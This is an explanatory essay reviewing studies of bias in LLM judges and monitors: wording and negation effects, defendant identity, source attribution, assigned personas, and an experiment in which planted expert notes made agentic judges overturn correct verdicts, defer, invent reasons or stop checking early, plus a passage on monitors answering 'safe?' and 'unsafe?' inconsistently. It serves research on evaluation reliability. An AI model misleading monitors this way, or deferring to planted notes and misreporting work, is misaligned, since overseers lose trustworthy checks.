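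Jev's shifts were larger than that. With an 80% threshold, a program would accept the certain option in the classic problem under the gain wording (95%) but refer it to a person under the loss wording (60%). In the reworded scenario, a program with a 75% threshold would instead refer the gain version (69%) and accept the loss version (79%). A developer couldn't fix this by subtracting a fixed amount from the percentage for every loss-worded problem, because that would help in one scenario and make the other worse.

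### "Should" and "should not"

A question can also come in a positive or a negative form. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested 16 models on 14 moral dilemmas, such as whether a hospital may override a patient's refusal of treatment. One version stated that the people involved should take the action, another stated that they should not, and the models agreed or disagreed with each. Two longer versions also mentioned the goal of the action. Each model responded 30 times to every version.

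Elkins and Chun count both agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not" as support for the action. Their Negation Sensitivity Index is the difference between the highest and lowest rates of support:

NSI = highest support rate − lowest support rate

An index of 0 means that the wording made no difference, and 1 means a complete reversal.

For the four small open-weight models (models that anyone can download), average support was 24% with "should" and 77% with "should not". Disagreeing with "should not" counted as support, so these models agreed with the "should" wording 24% of the time and the "should not" wording 23% of the time. On average, they responded almost as if the word "not" were missing, and they usually disagreed with either wording. One of the longer versions raised their apparent support to 100%.

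Rejecting both statements can be coherent, since an action may be allowed without being required. But when people coded 198 of the responses by hand, they found only one that expressed this view. The two-answer format is a more serious problem because it doesn't let a model abstain. Elkins and Chun found that this format overstated genuine endorsement by 38%, so a swing of 53 points exaggerates how far the models' opinions changed. The hand coding still confirmed that some of the change was real.

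Commercial models were mostly more stable, although agreement between models fell from 73% with "should" to 59% with "should not". The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was 57% less sensitive to the wording than the non-reasoning version. Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the sensitivity, so random variation is not the main cause.

Other tests also find effects of positive and negative wording, but the direction varies. In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) gave eight models questions about social groups for which the right answer was "unknown". On average, the models' bias toward stereotypes was twice as large when the question was negative. But when the prompts invited stereotyped content, all eight models gave harmful responses more often under the positive wording (8.8% against 3.5% for Llama 3.2 3B). Perhaps the models recognise an openly insulting request more easily. Some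 of the pairs also don't meet the strict definition of framing, since "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men" are different claims.

### "Is this safe?" and "Is this unsafe?"

The models in the moral dilemmas gave their own opinions, so they too were acting as decision-makers or advisers. Elkins and Chun did try an LLM as an evaluator, to classify the responses, but they compared its classifications with those of human coders and didn't test whether wording affected them. The LLM tended to classify abstentions as definite verdicts, and they concluded that it couldn't replace the human coders.

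The task in *Framing QA* is closer to an LLM judge's, because the model has to classify a text that someone else wrote. In the small-claims example, the model answered yes to both "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?" Across nine open models, Kim and colleagues found that a model could have high average accuracy and still get every version right in almost no cases. That standard is very demanding, because each yes/no case came in at least 54 versions. A model with no framing bias and an independent 90% chance of getting each version right would get all 54 right in only 0.3% of cases.

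For a monitor, the natural pair of questions is "Is this action safe?" and "Is this action unsafe?" None of these experiments put that pair to a monitor. It would be a cleaner test than "should" and "should not", because every action is one or the other once the developer has drawn the line. A consistent monitor would therefore satisfy

P(yes to "safe?") + P(yes to "unsafe?") = 1

Suppose a monitor leans toward "no", as the small models did in the moral dilemmas, and for 15 of 100 actions it answers no both when asked whether the action is safe and when asked whether it is unsafe. A program that asks the first question will raise an alarm on those 15 actions, while one that asks the second will let them all through. Developers could find such cases by asking both questions about each action and counting the actions that get the same answer to both, repeating each question a few times to separate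 the effect of the wording from noise.

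## Persona: who is judged and who the judge is told to be

A model's verdict can also depend on who is involved in a case, even when the facts stay the same. Suppose a model is deciding whether to refund a customer for a broken heater. Its verdict might depend on a trait of the person judged, such as whether the customer is a surgeon or a cleaner. It might depend on the source of a text, such as whether the report on the heater comes from a famous laboratory or an obscure one. It might also depend on the role the prompt gives the model, such as a strict auditor. The customer's job is irrelevant to the refund, but the laboratory's reputation may be useful evidence. The role is an instruction, so a model that becomes stricter as an auditor is partly doing what the developer asked.

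### A war-crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A lower court had convicted a man of aiding and abetting war crimes, and the judges could affirm or reverse the conviction. Some judges read that the defendant was a regretful, conciliatory Croat, and others that he was a hateful, nationalist Serb. His attitude might matter for his sentence, but not for whether he aided a crime. The precedent in the file also varied, and supported either affirming or (more weakly) reversing.

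The share of judges who affirmed differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants, or roughly seven of the about 16 judges assigned to each. The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant. None of the judges' written reasons mentioned the defendant's character.

*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 of the judges with 91 students from elite US law schools. Unlike the judges, the students followed the precedent and ignored the defendant. Posner and Saran gave the same case to GPT-4o in *Judge AI* (2025), and it behaved like the students.

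Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude drafted and they edited, describes how they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

### How strong is the effect in judges?

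The contrast between judges and GPT-4o depends on a few dozen people, and later experiments found much less sympathy. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, extended the war-crimes experiment to 299 judges in seven countries, 29 of them from the original US experiment. Across the whole sample, judges affirmed the Serb's conviction nine points more often than the Croat's, a difference that could still be due to chance (p = 0.06). If the gap was about 45 points among the 29 Americans, the other 270 judges averaged only about 5 points:

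(299 × 9 − 29 × 45) / 270 ≈ 5

This rough calculation, which assumes an even split of defendants in each country, suggests that US judges accounted for nearly half of the overall effect. The finding that precedent had little influence was more robust. The strongest precedent for reversal was a disguised version of the tribunal's actual decision on the same facts, and it lowered the affirmance rate by only six points compared with the precedent for affirming.

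In another experiment, reported in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) asked 61 federal judges to decide a car accident case in which the outcome depended on which state's law applied. Some judges had to follow a fixed rule that selected the law of the place where the accident happened. The others had to follow an open-ended standard that selected the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann also varied which result the law favoured and which party was more sympathetic. They found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did.

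The judges did lean toward the injured party in general. Klerman and Spamann's summary, *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Lutzi, 2023), mentions some bias in favour of plaintiffs under both the rule and the standard. Their 2021 working paper reports that many judges chose full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages.

Posner and Saran gave this case to GPT-5 in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). GPT-5 followed the law in every condition, under both the rule and the standard, and so did Gemini 3 Pro. In a lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner contrasted this with the human judges, who decided inconsistently and sometimes made factual or legal mistakes.

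In the accident case, sympathy made no detectable difference to the judges or the models. The case therefore doesn't show that judges are swayed by sympathy, though people often cite the two comparisons together as evidence that judges are and models are not. It shows that the models applied a legal test more reliably, which is a difference in accuracy, apart from the judges' tilt toward plaintiffs. The test is also narrow and has a fairly definite answer, so the result is weak evidence about cases the law doesn't settle.

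### Were the judges biased, or using discretion?

If the sympathy effect in the war-crimes appeal is real, the obvious interpretation is that the judges were biased and GPT-4o did their job better. The legal question was what counts as aiding and abetting, and the answer can't depend on whether the defendant is sorry.

Posner and Saran lean toward the opposite view. They argue that a good judge can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad result, and that this apparent weakness is a strength. Their main evidence, quoted by Norton and Rapoport (2025) in *Cyber-U*, is that GPT-4o decided almost as the students did. By this argument, GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges than professionals.

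That argument assumes that whatever judges do differently from students is an improvement. Experience might instead make people more confident in their sense of who deserves to win, as it made German judges more certain of sentences that an anchor had shifted.

A bigger problem with the appeal to discretion is that a judge who thinks the precedent defines aiding and abetting too broadly has the same reason to reverse the conviction whether the defendant is a Croat or a Serb. Discretion can therefore explain why judges gave little weight to precedent, but it is much harder to see how it justifies convicting one man and acquitting the other for the same acts. Awarding a crash victim full compensation despite a cap on damages is easier to defend as discretion, since it could reflect a general view about what injured people deserve.

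If the judges thought the defendant's remorse was a good reason, they might have said so in their written reasons, but they didn't. This isn't decisive, because judges have an interest in sounding impartial, and Spamann and colleagues treat judicial opinions as poor evidence of how judges think. Norton, a bankruptcy judge, describes her practice as more rule-bound than the discretion theory suggests. When the law compels her to set a bad precedent, she says, "I will hold my nose and do it". But she adds that bankruptcy judges have limited room to do what is fair.

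The gap between judges' stated reasons and their decisions may also explain GPT-4o's behaviour. Posner suggests that models learn law from its "official story", the formal reasoning in published opinions. If opinions discuss precedent and leave out sympathy, a model trained on them would learn to do the same, as would a law student. But GPT-4o may also have learned about this case, since the appeal is based on a real one and Spamann and colleagues released their materials in 2020.

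Which behaviour is better depends on the job. A court may want some mercy, but a developer who writes a marking guide for an LLM judge usually wants it to apply the guide to every answer, whoever wrote it. GPT-4o was that rigid in this appeal, but it is not always.

### A mock trial with three models

*LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) used language models to repeat a 2023 experiment in which Fraser and colleagues had asked people to act as jurors in a sexual assault trial. The eight-page trial transcript had 24 versions, which varied the defendant's race (Black or White), his occupation (landscaper or dentist), the number of accusers (one or five) and the time between the alleged assault and the accusation (5, 20 or 35 years). GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judged every version 32 times, 2,304 runs in all, rating the probability of guilt from 0 to 100 and then giving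 a verdict.

The table shows what raised the odds of a guilty verdict, with the human results for comparison.

| Version with more guilty verdicts from the models | Odds ratio | Result in people |
|---|---|---|
| White rather than Black | 1.58 | Same direction |
| Dentist rather than landscaper | 1.25 | No robust effect |
| Five accusers rather than one | 18.16 | Same direction |
| Delay of 5 years rather than 35 | 1.60 | No robust effect |

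An odds ratio of 1.58 means the odds of conviction were 58% higher for the White defendant. Since the models convicted in only 21% of trials, they convicted roughly 24% of White defendants and 18% of Black ones. The number of accusers had a far larger effect, but five accusations are arguably evidence, even if courts limit the use of such information. A long delay can also be relevant because it can affect how well a witness remembers. Of the four cues, race and occupation are the most clearly irrelevant.

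The race effect came from the two OpenAI models. Claude hardly ever convicted anyone, and its guilt ratings stayed close to 62 whatever the defendant's race. The models as a group also had a higher threshold for conviction than people did. They rated the probability of guilt at about 64 on average, compared with 59 for people, but convicted less than half as often (21% against 49%).

The race effect could have come from the nine questions the models had to answer before the verdict, including how worried they were about appearing racist. Their stated worry was noticeably higher when the defendant was Black (a correlation of 0.43), so the questions may have drawn attention to race. But they can't be the whole explanation, because Sun and colleagues had already found a bias against White defendants in a pilot study, before they added the questions.

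Sun and colleagues used the answers to investigate why the models convicted more White defendants. The models rated the White defendant as slightly more typical of sex offenders and less credible, and Sun and colleagues argue that these judgments explain part of the difference in convictions. This is weak evidence of a mechanism, because a model that already leans toward a guilty verdict may rate the defendant as less credible as a result, and the experiment can't rule this out.

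Sun and colleagues also showed the models two transcripts at once, identical except for one trait, and asked which defendant was more likely to be guilty. They report that neither GPT-4o nor o1 showed a racial bias in this test. When the defendants' occupations differed, o1 always picked the landscaper, although dentists had been more likely to be convicted in the separate trials. A side-by-side comparison makes the trait obvious, so a model may respond to what the comparison seems to be about rather than to the case. Developers who test this way could miss a bias that appears in ordinary use, or find the opposite bias.

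### 161 versions of the same judgment

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, tested identity on a much larger scale. They started with 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and listed 65 features that should not affect the prison term, with 161 possible values between them. The features included traits of the defendant or victim, such as sex, ethnicity and education, and details of the proceedings, such as the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online. They rewrote the relevant line in each judgment to produce 177,100 versions, and had 16 models set prison terms.

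Their measure of bias compares each case only with rewritten versions of itself:

ln(sentence in months + 1) = level for that case + α × trait + error

The trait variable is 1 if the rewritten version has the trait and 0 if not. The logarithm makes the effect proportional, so an α of 0.05 would mean that the trait lengthens sentences by about 5%, whether the usual sentence is one year or ten. Because the level for each case accounts for everything the versions share, a trait can't appear to lengthen sentences merely because people who have it commit worse crimes.

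Hu and colleagues found biases in all 16 models. The biases were more pronounced for demographic traits than for other features, and a model's size, release date and country of origin made no significant difference. They removed some offences where a trait could legitimately matter, such as bribery when they varied the defendant's occupation. With so many versions, however, even a very small shift in sentencing can be statistically significant, so the number of biases a model shows is a poor guide to how much each one matters.

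Models that predicted the real sentences more accurately tended to be more biased, possibly because both accuracy and bias come from learning the patterns in past judgments. Hu and colleagues give the example of higher courts, which handle more serious crimes. A model could learn that higher courts hand out longer sentences and then add months to the sentence for an ordinary theft because of the court's name. This could happen even if no human judge was biased, because the model would be applying a true correlation to a case where the reason for it is missing.

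### Prestige and victims

A smaller study, *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026), looked at prestige. It tested five models, aiming for ten valid answers to each prompt, and compared the results with earlier research on people. Liu calls the effect of prestige a halo effect, meaning that one good trait influences unrelated judgments. In two of the cases, though, the models treated the prestigious party more harshly. A famous company had to pay more for discriminating against its staff, and a doctor who stole from patients sometimes got a longer sentence than a receptionist who did the same.

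Liu also measured the virtuous victim effect, in which people rate someone as more moral merely because another person has wronged them. In the scenario, a student called Lucia lends a classmate her iPad, and in one version the classmate breaks it. The models rated Lucia's character on a nine-point scale. The averages in the table come from Liu's figures for each model.

| Effect | People | Models, average | Models, range |
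|---|---|---|---|
| Damages from a prestigious company, as a multiple of an ordinary one's | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.6 to 3.0 |
| Extra sentence for the doctor, in months | 8 | 3 | −3 to 13 |
| Extra moral credit for the victim, in points | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 to 1.9 |

The models seem less affected by prestige than people are, and more affected by victimhood. But Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards in the discrimination case ranged from $20 million to $325 million, and an average of ten such numbers could easily change on a rerun. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answer in the embezzlement case. The human figures come from different studies with different materials, and the human figure for companies comes from an analysis of cases.

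Prestige may also have been relevant. A doctor who steals from patients abuses a position of trust, which many people would consider worse. A large company can pay more, so a court may need a larger award to deter it. The case of Lucia's iPad is a cleaner test, since a classmate's carelessness is not evidence about Lucia's character.

### Why the studies disagree

The defendant's character didn't affect GPT-4o's decisions in the war-crimes appeal, but the defendant's race did in the mock trial, so testing different models doesn't fully explain the conflicting results. Several differences in study design could explain them.

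The most important difference may be the kind of question. In *Judge AI*, the facts of the appeal were agreed and the judge had to say what the law meant, whereas the mock jurors in *LLMs as Jurors* had to decide whom to believe. A model that looks for a legal reason will find none in the defendant's remorse, but a stereotype can influence how credible a witness seems without appearing as a reason. Both papers' findings about GPT-4o could therefore be right.

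A second explanation is that the appeal was not a close case for GPT-4o. The model followed the precedent strongly, and a cue that can change the outcome of a borderline case may have no visible effect on a clear one. The choice between affirming and reversing would also hide small shifts, just as Jev's answers hid most of the effect of framing. A rating out of 100, a sentence in months and an award in dollars all reveal such shifts.

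Sample size matters too. The race effect in the mock trial was about six points, based on more than a thousand trials for each race. An effect that small would not be detectable in an experiment on 31 judges, and the sympathy effect in the judges was detectable only because it was so large.

The studies also differ in which people they compare models with. Sun and colleagues used lay people, while Posner and Saran used judges and students. Holste and Spamann (2025) reviewed the research in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* and concluded that lay people behave very differently from judges in specifically legal tasks. "More biased than people" can therefore mean different things depending on which people the researchers chose.

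These differences are enough to explain the conflict, but no experiment has shown that they do. Researchers could test this by putting the Croat and the Serb into a case with disputed facts, or by varying the defendant's race in the appeal, and asking GPT-4o for a probability each time. For now, the fact that sympathy didn't affect GPT-4o's judgments in one appeal is a poor reason to expect that identity won't affect an LLM judge's judgments elsewhere.

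### Who wrote the text

LLM judges more often evaluate texts than defendants, and they may be told who wrote the text. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) asked four models how much they agreed with 4,800 statements on 24 social, political and public health topics. They kept each statement the same but attributed it to no one, to another language model, or to a person of a stated nationality. The models largely agreed with one another when no author was given. All four gave lower ratings when a statement was attributed to a Chinese person, and the drop was largest for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model.

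That last detail counts against the simple theory that models favour sources from their own country. People sometimes judge members of their own group more harshly when they misbehave, which psychologists call the black sheep effect, but nothing in the experiment shows that a model belongs to a group in that sense. The experiment also measured agreement with opinions, which is different from marking quality. It does show that the name on a text can change how a model rates its content, and an essay marker that did the same would be unfair to the people whose essays it marked.

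In Liu's study, models rated how likely they were to impose a death sentence after an expert witness from either Yale or Ohio State testified about the defendant's mental state. In earlier research on people, ratings were about 1.5 points higher on a ten-point scale when the witness came from the less prestigious university. In the four models that answered, the difference was between 0.1 and 0.6 points. It is often reasonable for a judge who can't check a claim to give some weight to the source's expertise, but both universities employ competent psychiatrists, so the smaller difference looks like an improvement.

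There is less excuse for relying on the author's name when the whole work is in the prompt. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, so if the judge can follow the proof, hiding the name doesn't make the verdict less accurate. If the judge can't follow it, the name may improve its guess, but the verdict is then no longer an independent check. The judge's own name is a special case, because models can favour what they take to be their own work.

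### Giving the judge a character

The experiments so far varied the person or the source, but not the judge. The jury study *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* also varied the judge. It used 500 invented criminal cases, written to be controversial, and 12 invented jurors with political views from −5 (most conservative) to +5 (most liberal). Twenty models played these jurors and chose between acquittal and a list of charges. A legal expert had rated the severity of each charge from 0 to 15.

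The politics assigned to the jurors clearly affected their verdicts across the models. Conservative jurors chose more severe verdicts than neutral jurors, who chose more severe verdicts than liberal ones. Research on human jurors has also found that conservatives convict more readily.

Each case also had two possible defendants with the same evidence against them. One fitted a common stereotype, and the other contradicted it, for instance by being a wealthy member of a minority. A score from −5 to +5 showed whether conservatives or liberals would be more likely to feel for each defendant, and the study multiplied it by the juror's politics:

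background fit = juror's ideology × defendant's affinity

A liberal juror at +3 has a fit of +12 with a defendant at +4, while a conservative juror at −3 has a fit of −12 with the same defendant. In nearly all the models, jurors were more lenient toward the stereotypical defendant when the fit was positive and harsher when it was negative.

The study also gave each juror the case with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. In most models, the statement helped the defendant more when the fit was better, and fit influenced the statement's effect more consistently than its emotional force or remorse did. One simulated juror said that, as a father and small-business owner, he trusted the defendant.

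Emotion alone gave little advantage. The statement left the verdict unchanged in roughly 70% to 85% of decisions, and 15 of the 20 models became slightly harsher on average after reading it. Some models treated remorse as an admission. These results roughly match GPT-4o's lack of sympathy in the war-crimes appeal, though the jury study can't separate the effect of a statement's emotion from that of the extra facts and inconsistencies that came with it.

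The match with human jurors is less impressive because the prompts came close to specifying it. One profile described a young woman who had attended Black Lives Matter protests, gave her political leaning as +3, and added that she was likely to emphasise defendants' rights. A model that treats defendants gently after reading this profile is following its instructions. GPT-5.4 also wrote the jurors, the cases and the statements, and generated the scores for which political side would sympathise with each defendant, although human experts checked the cases and the scores. Some of the pattern may therefore come from how GPT-5.4 portrays liberals and conservatives, which other models then reproduced.

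In the jury study, the jurors favoured people like themselves even though the prompts didn't tell them to. A role can therefore introduce preferences that the developer never specified. The study doesn't show that the models are politically biased when they judge without a role. A developer who tells an LLM judge to act as a sceptical investor or a caring teacher may also get a different standard for some authors, as well as a different tone. The developer can check by running the same cases with and without the role and seeing whether the change in marks depends on who is being marked.

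Not every role has this effect. GPT-4o stayed a formalist when Posner and Saran asked it to predict what a panel of judges would do. "A panel of judges" suggests impartial people who follow precedent, so the request may have reinforced the behaviour it was supposed to change. The jurors, by contrast, had biographies and stated politics, and no precedent settled their cases. Prompts that make the model a "legal expert" to remove bias may have the same problem as the panel prompt, because the model will supply its own idea of how such an expert decides.

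## Earlier opinions and the judge's own work

Before deciding a case, a judge may know what someone else thinks of it, or may have already ruled on part of it. A trial judge often reads the case file before hearing witnesses, and in some courts the judge who orders a suspect's detention can later decide whether the suspect is guilty. An LLM judge may receive a reviewer's note along with the work, or have to rate something it has just written.

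*Tunnel Vision in Decisions on Guilt* (Maegherman, 2023) defines confirmation bias as the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief, either by paying more attention to it or by interpreting other information to fit. Commitment is narrower because it concerns a decision the judge has made personally, whereas the belief in confirmation bias can come from anywhere. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people invested more in a failing project because they had started it, and remembered the options they had chosen as better than they were.

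### What judges look for

In a classic test of confirmation bias, people see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, and must turn over only those needed to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is E and 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Turning over the 4 can only produce an example that fits. Maegherman reports that fewer than 10% of people usually get this right, compared with 32% and 22% of Dutch judges in two surveys, though the task is very different from assessing a criminal file.

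In *Context effect and confirmation bias in criminal fact finding*, Rassin (2020) gave 105 Dutch criminal judges a ten-page file about an assault. In one version, the victim had permanently lost memory and language, and the suspect was a psychopath with four earlier offences and an untrustworthy face. In the other, the victim's amnesia was mild and temporary, and the suspect had a trustworthy face, no psychiatric problems and one offence from when he was 11. The evidence in his favour also came earlier in the file. None of these differences is legally relevant to whether he did it, but 62% of the judges convicted him in the first version and 32% in the second.

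The judges then chose further investigations from a list of 18, half of which Rassin classed as incriminating and half as exonerating. Judges who had voted to convict chose an average of 0.76 exonerating investigations, compared with 1.75 for those who had voted to acquit. Both groups chose about 2.3 incriminating ones on average. Rassin interprets the difference as confirmation bias.

This comparison isn't randomized, because the judges' own verdicts determined which group they were in. The randomized comparison, between the two versions of the file, gave a different result. Judges who read the harsher version chose more incriminating investigations (2.67 against 1.98), but there was no clear difference in exonerating ones. About two fifths of the extra incriminating investigations were requests to test clothes for the suspect's DNA, and such a test can also clear him. The experiment is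 therefore better evidence that irrelevant details affect convictions than that judges search one-sidedly. Rassin also never told the judges what the investigations found, so the experiment can't show whether a one-sided search changes verdicts.

Maegherman describes an older German experiment that more closely resembled a trial. Judges first read a file that was either mainly incriminating or less so, and then all read the same trial proceedings. Of those who read the more incriminating file, 82% would convict, compared with 53% of the others. Whether this difference was a mistake depends on what the trial covered. If the first file contained sound evidence that never came up at trial, a judge could reasonably take it into account, although a court may have to ignore it.

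### Judges who ordered the detention

A judge's own earlier decision is a cleaner cue because it gives the judge no new information about the case. In *‘Guilty, no doubt’*, Lidén, Gräns and Juslin (2019) gave 64 Swedish judges eight scenarios. These were based on real trials, according to Legal Cheek's *How to hack a judge’s brain with science*. The judges either decided for themselves whether to detain the defendant before trial or read what a colleague had decided. They then rated the defendant's trustworthiness and the strength of the evidence, and gave a verdict.

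Overall, the judges considered detained defendants less trustworthy. They also rated the incriminating evidence and the evidence as a whole as stronger, and were more likely to convict, when they had ordered the detention themselves than when a colleague had.

In *How does knowledge of detainment affect juror reasoning?*, Dewitt, Glatzel and Lagnado question whether jurors who take a defendant's detention into account are showing a simple bias. Detention suggests that someone saw grounds for suspicion. But if judges were using detention as information, they should give a colleague's decision more weight than their own, because it is a second opinion. The Swedish judges instead gave more weight to their own decisions.

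Their behaviour has another possible explanation. The judges chose whether to detain, whereas the experimenters supplied the colleague's decision. Suppose six of ten judges find the evidence in a case strong, and those six detain the defendant and later convict him. The conviction rate among judges who ordered detention is then 100%. If all ten judges instead read that a colleague had ordered detention, the same six convict, and the rate is 60%. The rates differ even though the earlier decision influenced nobody.

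A 2009 experiment by O'Brien, which Maegherman also describes, avoids this problem, though its participants weren't judges. Everyone read a mock case file, and O'Brien asked only some to name a prime suspect partway through. Those who did seemed more biased in their later reasoning. Research on Swedish prosecutors provides similar evidence. *From devil’s advocate to crime fighter* (2019) gave 40 of them eight scenarios in which either they or a colleague had decided whether to arrest a suspect. Maegherman reports that prosecutors in the Swedish research leaned toward confirming guilt after deciding to press charges, but not before.

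Not every early opinion has this effect. In the Polish experiment on the order of evidence, giving an interim rating moved people's final ratings further toward the later evidence, and so away from their interim rating. Perhaps people become more committed to an opinion by accusing or detaining someone than by choosing a number on a scale.

### An expert's note to an agentic judge

An agentic judge can inspect the work itself, so it should be hard to mislead with someone else's opinion. Brown and colleagues tested this on about 980 runs by AI agents, from five datasets covering database tasks, file tasks, web research, command-line tasks and fixes to real software. Four judges each evaluated every run three times, and the majority result became that judge's verdict. Each judge then evaluated the run again with a note that contradicted its verdict. According to the note, a domain expert had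 already reviewed the run and "determined with confidence" that the agent had met all the requirements or, for runs the judge had passed, that it had left some unmet.

The note was therefore true if the judge had been wrong and false otherwise. Automatic checks supplied the correct answers. The table combines the five datasets.

| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy with the note |
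|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) | 75.1% |

Opus was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate with it. The paper's headline figure of up to 40% comes from Opus's 38%. Rates for single datasets vary much more, from 3% for Sonnet on software fixes to 77% for Qwen on databases, though the 77% represents only 36 of 47 verdicts.

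Even a casual remark had some effect. Overall, the judges reversed 8% of their correct verdicts after a note from someone who had "only skimmed this quickly" and thought the verdict might be wrong, compared with 26% after the expert's note. Some of that 8% is probably noise.

### Was it wrong to trust the expert?

As with the random earlier scores, the judges could not know that the opinion was invented. Suppose a judge puts the odds that a run succeeded at 3 to 1, which roughly matches these judges' accuracy. An expert who is right nine times out of ten then reports a failure. If the judge and the expert make independent mistakes, Bayes' rule divides the odds by 9, leaving 1 to 3, and the judge should change its verdict.

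In the run that moved 200 rows of data, however, the judge was 99% confident of success after checking the database. The same expert's opinion would lower the odds of success from 99:1 to 11:1, so the judge should still pass the run. When given the note, the judge wrote "I defer to the expert's judgment" and marked the run as a failure. Deference is hardest to defend in cases like this, where the judge has already seen the evidence the expert would have checked.

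However, all four judges changed their verdicts more often when the note was true than when it was false, so they weren't following it blindly. The difference may be partly because judges make more mistakes on difficult runs, where any cue will change more verdicts. But when Brown and colleagues classified the corrections, they found that about a third came from a decisive new check. In one run, an agent had claimed that a film was on a director's list of favourites, and the web page with the list was blocked. The judge assumed the claim was true when it had no note, but with the note it found an archived copy of the page, and the film wasn't there. Most of the other corrections came from rereading the same evidence or deferring to a note that happened to be right.

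The experiment measures how far a judge will follow a bad note, which matters most to a developer who uses the judge to catch a reviewer's mistakes. Because every note contradicted the judge, only about a quarter were true. Notes from competent reviewers would be right more often, and many would agree with the judge, so the last column of the table does not predict how notes would affect a judge in practice.

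### Three ways to reach the wrong verdict

Brown and colleagues identify three routes to a harmful flip: over-trust, hallucination and under-investigation. In over-trust, the judge has the evidence for the right verdict but rules the other way. Sometimes it defers openly, as in the database run, and sometimes it interprets the evidence more harshly. For example, one agent had to identify five East Asian string instruments in a museum and called one of them a huqin. The museum labelled it an erhu, which is one type of huqin. The judge accepted "huqin" in two of three tries without the note. With the note, it found the same facts but failed the agent all three times for a wrong identification.

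A judge hallucinates when it makes up a reason. In one case, an agent correctly sorted nine files into folders by size, and the judge confirmed this. The judge then decided that the agent had worked in a backup folder and that a hidden checker would probably look elsewhere, although the judge's own command showed that this was the folder it was supposed to inspect.

Under-investigation means that the judge stops investigating too early. In one case, an agent had to analyse a database of 300,024 employees but built its own table with 12 rows. The judge graded this work with and without a note that the work was complete. Without the note, it made 30 tool calls, found the real tables and gave the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. With the note, it made 11 calls, never counted the real employees and gave the work 95.

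A panel of three models assigned each flip to one of these categories. It classed 67% of Sonnet's flips and 75% of Opus's as over-trust, while the failures of the two open-weight judges were spread more evenly across the categories. (The paper calls the Opus judge 4.6 in two passages about this analysis, but 4.7 in its methods and results.) If the panel is right, in most of their flips the Claude judges had what they needed for the correct verdict but didn't act on it.

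Three people independently checked 97 flips of pass/fail verdicts and classed 73% as over-trust, 18% as under-investigation and 9% as hallucination. They agreed with the panel that over-trust was the main cause, but the panel found 26 hallucinations where they found 9. This casts doubt on another of the paper's conclusions, that judges make up evidence mainly when the question has a checkable answer and defer when it is open-ended. The panel found over-trust in 46% of pass/fail flips and about two thirds of flips on open-ended questions, such as how robust the code was. The human figure of 73% for pass/fail flips would remove that difference, though the people didn't recheck the open-ended flips.

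The two Claude judges were also more likely to flip when they spent more turns investigating, while the open-weight judges were less likely to. This doesn't show that investigating longer made the Claude judges worse. A difficult run could cause both more turns and more flips, and a judge whose evidence contradicts an expert may keep looking for a way to reconcile the two.

### Which notes had the most effect?

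To compare wordings, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 a list of seven or nine types of error and asked which of them appeared in a failed run. The notes named all the types on the list. The researchers measured how many of the errors that Sonnet had left unmarked it now marked:

effect = (errors marked with the note − errors marked without it) / (errors on the list − errors marked without it)

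If Sonnet marks two of seven errors without the note and five with it, the effect is 3/5 = 60%. Because there is no answer key for these errors, the effect measures only how much the note changed Sonnet's marking, and some of the additional errors it marked may have been real.

The main difference was whether an expert's note asserted the errors or asked for them to be verified. The effect was 65% when the note stated as fact that the run contained the errors, and 22% when it said that the expert had flagged them and that they should be verified. The effect also fell as the wording weakened, from 62% for "definitely" to 41% for "likely" and 22% for "possibly".

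The source of the note mattered as well.

| Claimed source | Effect |
|---|---|
| Domain expert | 80% |
| Reviewer | 69% |
| No source named | 62% |
| Automated checker | 54% |
| Earlier LLM judge | 38% |

An unattributed assertion moved Sonnet more than one from an automated checker did, so authority strengthens the effect but isn't necessary for it. Small differences in the table mean little, because the same expert had an effect of 65% with one wording and 80% with another, although both wordings stated the errors as facts.

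The low figure for LLM judges may have a parallel in court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges often override algorithmic risk scores for defendants, and that the scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. But those judges weren't choosing between a machine's opinion and a human expert's, so it isn't clear that they discount machines in particular.

The effect also depended on where the note appeared. The strongest note had an effect of 77% in the system prompt (where developers put their general instructions), 66% in a final message from the user, and 43% among the steps of the run that Sonnet was judging. Repeating it 25 times among those steps did not increase the effect.

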